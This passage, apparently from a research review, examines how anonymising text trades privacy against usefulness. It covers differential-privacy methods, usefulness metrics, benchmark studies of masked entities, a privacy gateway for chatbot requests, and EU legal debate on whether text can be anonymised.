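The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply the odds between two originals by at most e^ε. TRIP-RAG's proof gives no such limit. With ε = 1, a reader who thought two originals equally likely can become at most 73% sure of one. With ε = 5, the value Zhu and colleagues used for LPRAG, that reader can become up to 99.3% sure.

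LPRAG's guarantee also covers only the entities it replaces, so a reader could still work out an entity from the rest of the text. Its random replacements damage the text too. In the example about conceiving, the doctor's advice to take folic acid became an instruction to start "Witness", followed by two stray characters.

DP-MLM, another method that Li and colleagues tested, rewrites text word by word and applies the guarantee to each word. At ε = 10 per word, the agents identified nobody, but none of the measured information survived. The agents failed because the text had lost its content, not because of the formal guarantee. An ε of 10 allows the odds for a single word to change by a factor of about 22,000, and the total allowance grows with every word. At ε = 140, the text kept 59.3% of the information and the agents identified between four and ten people, slightly fewer than with the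 iterative anonymiser. The formal guarantee at that setting is practically meaningless.

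## How much usefulness is lost when entities are removed?

How much usefulness is lost when entities are removed depends on what the reader wants from the text, and partly on how researchers measure the loss. After a tool had masked every named entity in Nora's message, a program that sorts insurance claims by type could still file it under roof damage, but a roofer couldn't use it to find the workshop.

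### How researchers measure usefulness

The cheapest measures count the words that survive. ROUGE-1 is usually calculated as

2 × (words in common) / (words in the original + words in the edited version),

so it runs from 0 to 1. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, also looks for matching runs of up to four words. Neither takes account of what the text is for.

Suppose a pharmacy wants to know which medicine to replace and reads only this sentence of Nora's message: "I had just flown home from Paris, and my insulin was still in my suitcase."

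| Edited sentence | ROUGE-1 | Can the pharmacy use it? |
|---|---|---|
| I had just flown home from [LOCATION], and my insulin was still in my suitcase. | 0.93 | Yes |
| I had just flown home from Paris, and my [PRODUCT] was still in my suitcase. | 0.93 | No |
| After a trip abroad, the writer's insulin is in her luggage. | 0.15 | Yes |

Masking "Paris" and masking "insulin" get the same score because each removes one of 15 words. The paraphrase shares only two words with the original and its BLEU score would be zero, but it still meets the pharmacy's needs.

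Low overlap doesn't guarantee privacy either. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a synthetic post in which the phrase "busy uni days" reveals the writer's education. One model changed "uni days" to "weekdays" and little else, which hid the clue and kept a ROUGE-1 (word overlap) score of 0.87. Another reworded most of the sentence, which lowered the score to 0.52, but an attacker could still infer the writer's education from its phrase "hectic academic days".

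Researchers measure the usefulness of searchable collections with *recall at k*, the share of the documents a search should find that appear in its first k results. By this measure, full redaction lost about half of the documents in TRIP-RAG's tests. Recall at k can overstate the loss, because a new result may answer the question as well as the one it displaced, or understate it, because a search may return the right document with the answer masked.

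Researchers can also run the same task on the original and anonymised versions of a text and compare the accuracy. The result applies only to that task. If the task is to name someone's occupation, a biography cut down to the word "footballer" still allows a correct answer, even though all the other information is lost.

People can judge whether a text is still useful, but this is slow, so many researchers use a language model instead. In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, Grötzner and Tippe tested such a judge by asking it and a human expert whether a chatbot's answer had lost critical information after Presidio edited the question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model and the expert agreed at 0.66 when the model saw the answer to the original question first, and at 0.78 when it saw that answer second. Grötzner and Tippe then dropped the automated score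 and relied on people.

### Sorting texts into categories

Removing entities often makes texts only slightly less useful when a program just has to sort them into categories. In *Redakto*, a paper about an anonymisation tool of the same name, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained three classifiers on original case texts to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then tested the classifiers on texts in which a recogniser had hidden people, places, organisations and dates, about 86 entities per document. The table gives the classifiers' scores, which reflect both missed violations and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

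| Treatment of entities | XLM-RoBERTa | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Type labels | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Random strings | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| "XXXX" | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Most of these differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. All the classifiers did worse on documents with more entities, whether or not the entities were redacted, probably because those documents are longer.

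Saha and colleagues report a similarly small effect when classifiers sorted 5,541 remarks by doctors into 20 kinds of intention. For example, a doctor who begins "miss [PERSON] is here for evaluation of facial pain" is giving the reason for a visit, whoever the patient is.

For these two tasks, it is fair to conclude that redacted text is about as useful as the original. But neither task needs much detail, and no doctor or lawyer judged whether the redacted text was good enough for their own work. The researchers also hid the entities with a general English recogniser, while the models they built for Redakto are trained on German, so the results don't measure the damage that Redakto's own mistakes might do.

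In *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?*, Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022) compared techniques on five clinical language tasks and answered the title's question with "It depends". The stronger techniques significantly reduced performance. Most techniques also failed to stop an attacker from re-identifying the texts with similarity search.

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a study by Vakili and colleagues, in which pseudonymising records before training a Swedish clinical model on them barely affected its performance.

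### Tasks that depend on names

Deußer and colleagues' own experiment covers a wider range of tasks. They gave 6,210 questions from 11 benchmarks to five language models, all released in 2024. A tool replaced each entity with a numbered label, so "London" became LOC-1 throughout a text and "Berlin" became LOC-2. The researchers put the original names back into the answers before scoring them. The table shows results for the two models with the highest average scores.

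| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini: original | GPT-4o mini: labels | Qwen2.5-72B: original | Qwen2.5-72B: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answering from retrieved documents) | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| WMT 2014 (English to German translation) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
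| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The number of entities doesn't explain why RGB scores collapsed. An RGB question and its documents mention entities 79 times on average, and a MuSR question mentions them 67 times, yet MuSR scores barely moved. Many MuSR questions are puzzles about invented characters. To solve one, a model may need to know that PERSON-1 had the key and PERSON-2 didn't, but not their names.

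RGB requires a model to find the answer among several documents, some of them irrelevant, and Deußer and colleagues suggest that the model relies on the real names to do this. The number of entities the model has to keep apart may also matter, since a typical RGB question involves 35 different entities and a MuSR question about nine.

On TruthfulQA, four of the five models did better without the names, perhaps because a familiar name can trigger a false association the model has memorised. Deußer and colleagues write that no model scored worse on this benchmark, but their table shows GPT-4o mini falling by a point. With 500 questions, a change this small means little.

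They also conclude that more capable models lose the most, since Qwen2.5 lost an average of 6.9 points and the weakest model, Teuken-7B, lost only 2.3. But Teuken already scored zero or almost zero on two benchmarks, so its score had less room to fall. All five models lost between 8% and 11% of their original averages. RGB accounts for more than half of the loss for both models in the table. Without it, each would have lost about three points.

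### Keeping entities apart

Studies conflict partly because their tools replace entities with different things. In the invented witness statement "[PERSON] told [PERSON] that [PERSON] had the key", a reader can't tell who had the key, or whether two people are involved or three. "PERSON-1 told PERSON-2 that PERSON-1 had the key" hides the names just as well, but shows that there are two people and that the speaker had the key.

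Deußer and colleagues compared ways of replacing entities on the MuSR benchmark. GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 with unnumbered labels, and 0.52 with the same marker for every entity. Random strings and partly hidden names such as "Lo\*\*\*\*", which also keep entities distinct, worked about as well as numbered labels. Telling the model about the anonymisation made no consistent difference.

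Scoring may exaggerate how much usefulness is lost when one marker replaces every entity. Nobody can turn the marker back into a name, so an answer that contains it may count as wrong even when the reasoning is right. Labelling someone consistently as PERSON-1 weakens privacy, because an attacker can collect everything the document reveals about that person.

### Hiding words by mistake

Tools also lower the scores by hiding words that identify nobody. In Deußer and colleagues' test, the tool masked "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses and three of the four answer options in a medical question. It also masked both exchange rates in a question about whether the euro had risen from $1.36 to $1.40, and the model answered that the euro had fallen. In a question about which country in Europe had the most Nobel laureates in science, masking "Europe" left no way to tell which continent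 was meant.

Such losses probably overstate how much usefulness a private document would lose if it were masked well, because many benchmark questions are about public facts that a careful editor would leave unmasked. Redakto filtered out some false detections before its tests, which may be one reason its losses were smaller.

### How people rated the answers

Grötzner and Tippe studied people who ask a hosted chatbot for help and don't want to send it private details. Their "privacy gateway" is a language model that rewrites the request before it leaves the user's organisation. It works in this order:

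1. Remove sensitive details that the request doesn't need.
2. Replace names and confidential details with consistent inventions.
3. Replace other identifying details with broader terms, such as "a leading UK university" for Oxford.
4. Mask whatever would still leave fewer than five people or organisations that fit.

Two reviewers compared the chatbot's answers to 127 original and edited requests, and a third settled their disagreements. They recorded a moderate loss if the new answer was sound but less precise, and a severe loss if the answer had become generic or the chatbot had refused or made something up for lack of context. The table gives the percentage of answers with each kind of loss.

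| Requests | Gateway: severe | Gateway: moderate | Presidio: severe | Presidio: moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests (75) | 16 | 1 | 17 | 3 |
| Invented requests full of private details (25) | 28 | 36 | 16 | 64 |
| Difficult requests, such as long career stories (27) | 15 | 33 | 41 | 30 |
| All (127) | 18 | 15 | 22 | 20 |

Overall, the gateway caused 23 severe losses and Presidio 28, a difference that could be due to chance. The gateway's clearest advantage was on the difficult requests, where Presidio broke up the stories by masking parts of them. On the requests full of private details, the gateway damaged fewer answers in total than Presidio but caused more severe losses.

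The two tools failed in different ways. One user asked whether Russians and Siberians fled north when the Mongols invaded. Presidio masked the peoples and the place, which made the question unanswerable, while the gateway left the question unchanged. In a programming question, Presidio mistook part of the code for a web address and corrupted it.

The gateway's worst failures came from replacing entities with false names or broader terms. One user needed help with error code ACT_005 in the program PhotoMaster Pro X. The gateway gave the program a false name but kept the code, so the chatbot looked at the wrong product and gave irrelevant advice. A label in place of the name would at least have shown that something was missing. Another user wanted to copy a particular code repository, which the gateway changed to "a public repository", so the chatbot could explain the procedure but not give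 the exact commands.

The gateway hid about 90% of the trade secrets that only the context revealed, compared with 3% for Presidio, yet its overall loss of usefulness was similar. But it took an average of 14 seconds per request and ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a hosted model used as a stand-in for a local one. The small models that the researchers ran on a consumer graphics card couldn't perform the task.

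### Choosing the trade-off for each task

If usefulness depends on the task, a tool could take its instructions from the task. Loiseau and colleagues automate this with a method they call adaptive anonymisation. The user supplies a measure of privacy, a measure of usefulness and 222 example texts, half for developing the instructions and half for checking them. The method works like this:

1. Start with a one-line instruction to anonymise a text.
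2. Have a language model follow it on a few examples, and score the results for privacy and usefulness.
3. Have the model read the scores and propose a better instruction.
4. Keep the new instruction if it improves the results, and discard any that another beats on both measures.
5. Repeat until the model has run 1,500 times.

This leaves a set of instructions, some more protective and others gentler, from which the user can choose.

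The next table compares the open model Qwen3-30B, given one instruction for each task, with two alternatives. OpenPII is a conventional detector of personal information, and the iterative anonymiser is Staab and colleagues' method, run here on GPT-5. Each cell gives the privacy score, then the usefulness score, both out of 100.

| Texts | Measure of privacy | Measure of usefulness | OpenPII | Iterative anonymiser | Adapted instruction |
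|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Attacker can't name the person in three guesses | A classifier can tell the occupation | 58 / 98 | 78 / 92 | 66 / 100 |
| Reddit-style posts | Attacker can't infer a personal attribute | ROUGE-1 | 9 / 97 | 64 / 58 | 23 / 94 |
| Court cases | Share of annotators' sensitive passages hidden | Similarity in meaning | 87 / 32 | 60 / 43 | 92 / 56 |
| Chatbot requests | Share of listed personal details removed | Quality of the answer, as a model judges it | 75 / 70 | 94 / 46 | 98 / 79 |
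| Medical cases | Change in writing style | Correct diagnosis | 4 / 60 | 24 / 46 | 25 / 46 |

The adapted instruction did better than both alternatives on both measures for the court cases and chatbot requests, so other methods lose some usefulness there unnecessarily.

On the Reddit-style posts, the adapted instruction changed the text little and stopped the attacker less than a quarter of the time. The iterative anonymiser stopped it much more often but greatly reduced ROUGE-1. Loiseau and colleagues write that their method consistently achieves a better trade-off than existing ones. By the plain average of the two scores, though, the iterative anonymiser did better on both posts and biographies, but it requires users to send GPT-5 the original text.

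Part of the trade-off between privacy and usefulness comes from how usefulness is measured. Anonymising the biographies seems to lose almost no usefulness because a text can lose nearly everything else and still reveal an occupation. Anonymising the posts seems to lose a lot because ROUGE-1 counts every changed word as a loss, whether or not the word mattered.

For the medical cases, the conflict comes partly from the text itself, because a patient's age, gender and ethnicity can matter to the diagnosis. The adapted instruction told the model to generalise these details but also to keep every fact needed for the diagnosis. The instruction led to a rate of correct diagnoses 14 points lower than OpenPII's. The privacy score for these cases measures only writing style, so it wouldn't show whether a reader could recognise a patient from a rare illness.

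### Does EU law make anonymised text useless?

A publisher can balance protection against usefulness only if the law permits it. Weitzenboeck and colleagues (2022) argued that the strictest reading of EU law makes it virtually impossible to anonymise text while the original exists. *Can text ever be truly anonymized legally?*, a guide from Norway's welfare agency, NAV, reproduces their case study.

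The strict reading comes from a 2014 opinion by EU data protection regulators. It requires, among other things, that nobody can link an anonymised record to another record about the same person, including the original.

Weitzenboeck and colleagues applied this to a widower's claim for benefits, one of 13,759 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They masked the names, dates, places and amounts, but the remaining phrases still identified the original. "Was advised that an appeal against" appears in only one of the cases. "Rejected his claim" and "could not be accepted" each appear in several, but only one case contains both. To satisfy the strict reading, they had to mask every phrase or combination of phrases that was unique to one case.

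| Version | One sentence from the case |
|---|---|
| Original | The applicant received child benefit in the sum of GBP 100 per month. |
| Identifiers masked | The applicant received child benefit in the sum of xxx per month. |
| Strict reading | The xxx xxx xxx xxx in the xxx xxx xxx xxx xxx xxx. |

In the whole extract, the only meaningful words left were "applicant", "born", "lives" and "law".

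Most of the deleted phrases reveal nothing about the widower unless the reader has the original, which includes his name anyway. Deleting the original would solve the problem, but other laws often forbid it. Ochs and Habernal call the conflict unsolvable for anyone with a legal duty to keep the original. NAV advises its readers to treat de-identified text as personal data unless they delete the original. In *A landmark ruling without a sequel*, the legal scholar Wenlong Li (2026) describes practitioners' long-standing objection that such a strict reading of the law risks making anonymisation unusable in practice.

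The main reply is that, under the law, only means of identification reasonably likely to be used count. Weitzenboeck and colleagues preferred this reading, and regulators have since moved towards it. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published a draft update to the 2014 opinion. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the likelihood of identification must be "insignificant" but need not be zero, and data can be anonymous even if the original survives. As in *EDPS v SRB*, whether data are anonymous also depends on what each recipient can find out. Even so, the widower's case would probably fail this test, because the court publishes its judgments and anyone can search them for a phrase.

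The draft also cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people, and it doesn't treat a contractual ban on identifying them as equivalent to a legal one. It offers a simpler assessment that ignores differences in what each recipient can access. However, text would often fail this assessment if the original still exists, and the organisation would then have to examine each recipient's position.

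Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, offer a technical reply, which is to reword revealing phrases instead of deleting them. They assume a reader who has all the originals and searches them for phrases. Their program looks for phrases of up to seven words, and combinations of up to three phrases, that occur in only one of the same 13,759 cases. A small language model rewrites these, and the program repeats the search until it finds none or the model can't find a suitable rewording.

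The test used 252 cases that Presidio had already masked. The table shows the share of links to the original that survived, and how similar in meaning the new text was to the masked text, by one of the two measures used.

| Method | Links through single phrases | Links including combinations | Similarity (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewriting by the same model | 60% | 70% | 0.97 |
| Rewording unique phrases | 0.1% | 43% | 0.99 |
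| Rewording unique phrases and combinations | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.96 |
| Random rewriting with differential privacy (ε = 10) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.36 |

Rewording phrases one at a time left 43% of the phrase-search links in place, because a combination of phrases can identify a document even when no single phrase does. Rewording the combinations as well removed nearly all the links and made the text only slightly less similar to the original. Protecting a document from phrase search therefore doesn't require making it as unreadable as the text in the widower's case.

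A program that compares meaning instead of wording could still match the two versions. Lison and Anderson argue that any general defence against this would distort the content so badly that anonymising it would be pointless. A high similarity score doesn't show that a lawyer could rely on the new wording. A model might change "struck out" to "dismissed" with almost no effect on the score, although the two can have different legal consequences.
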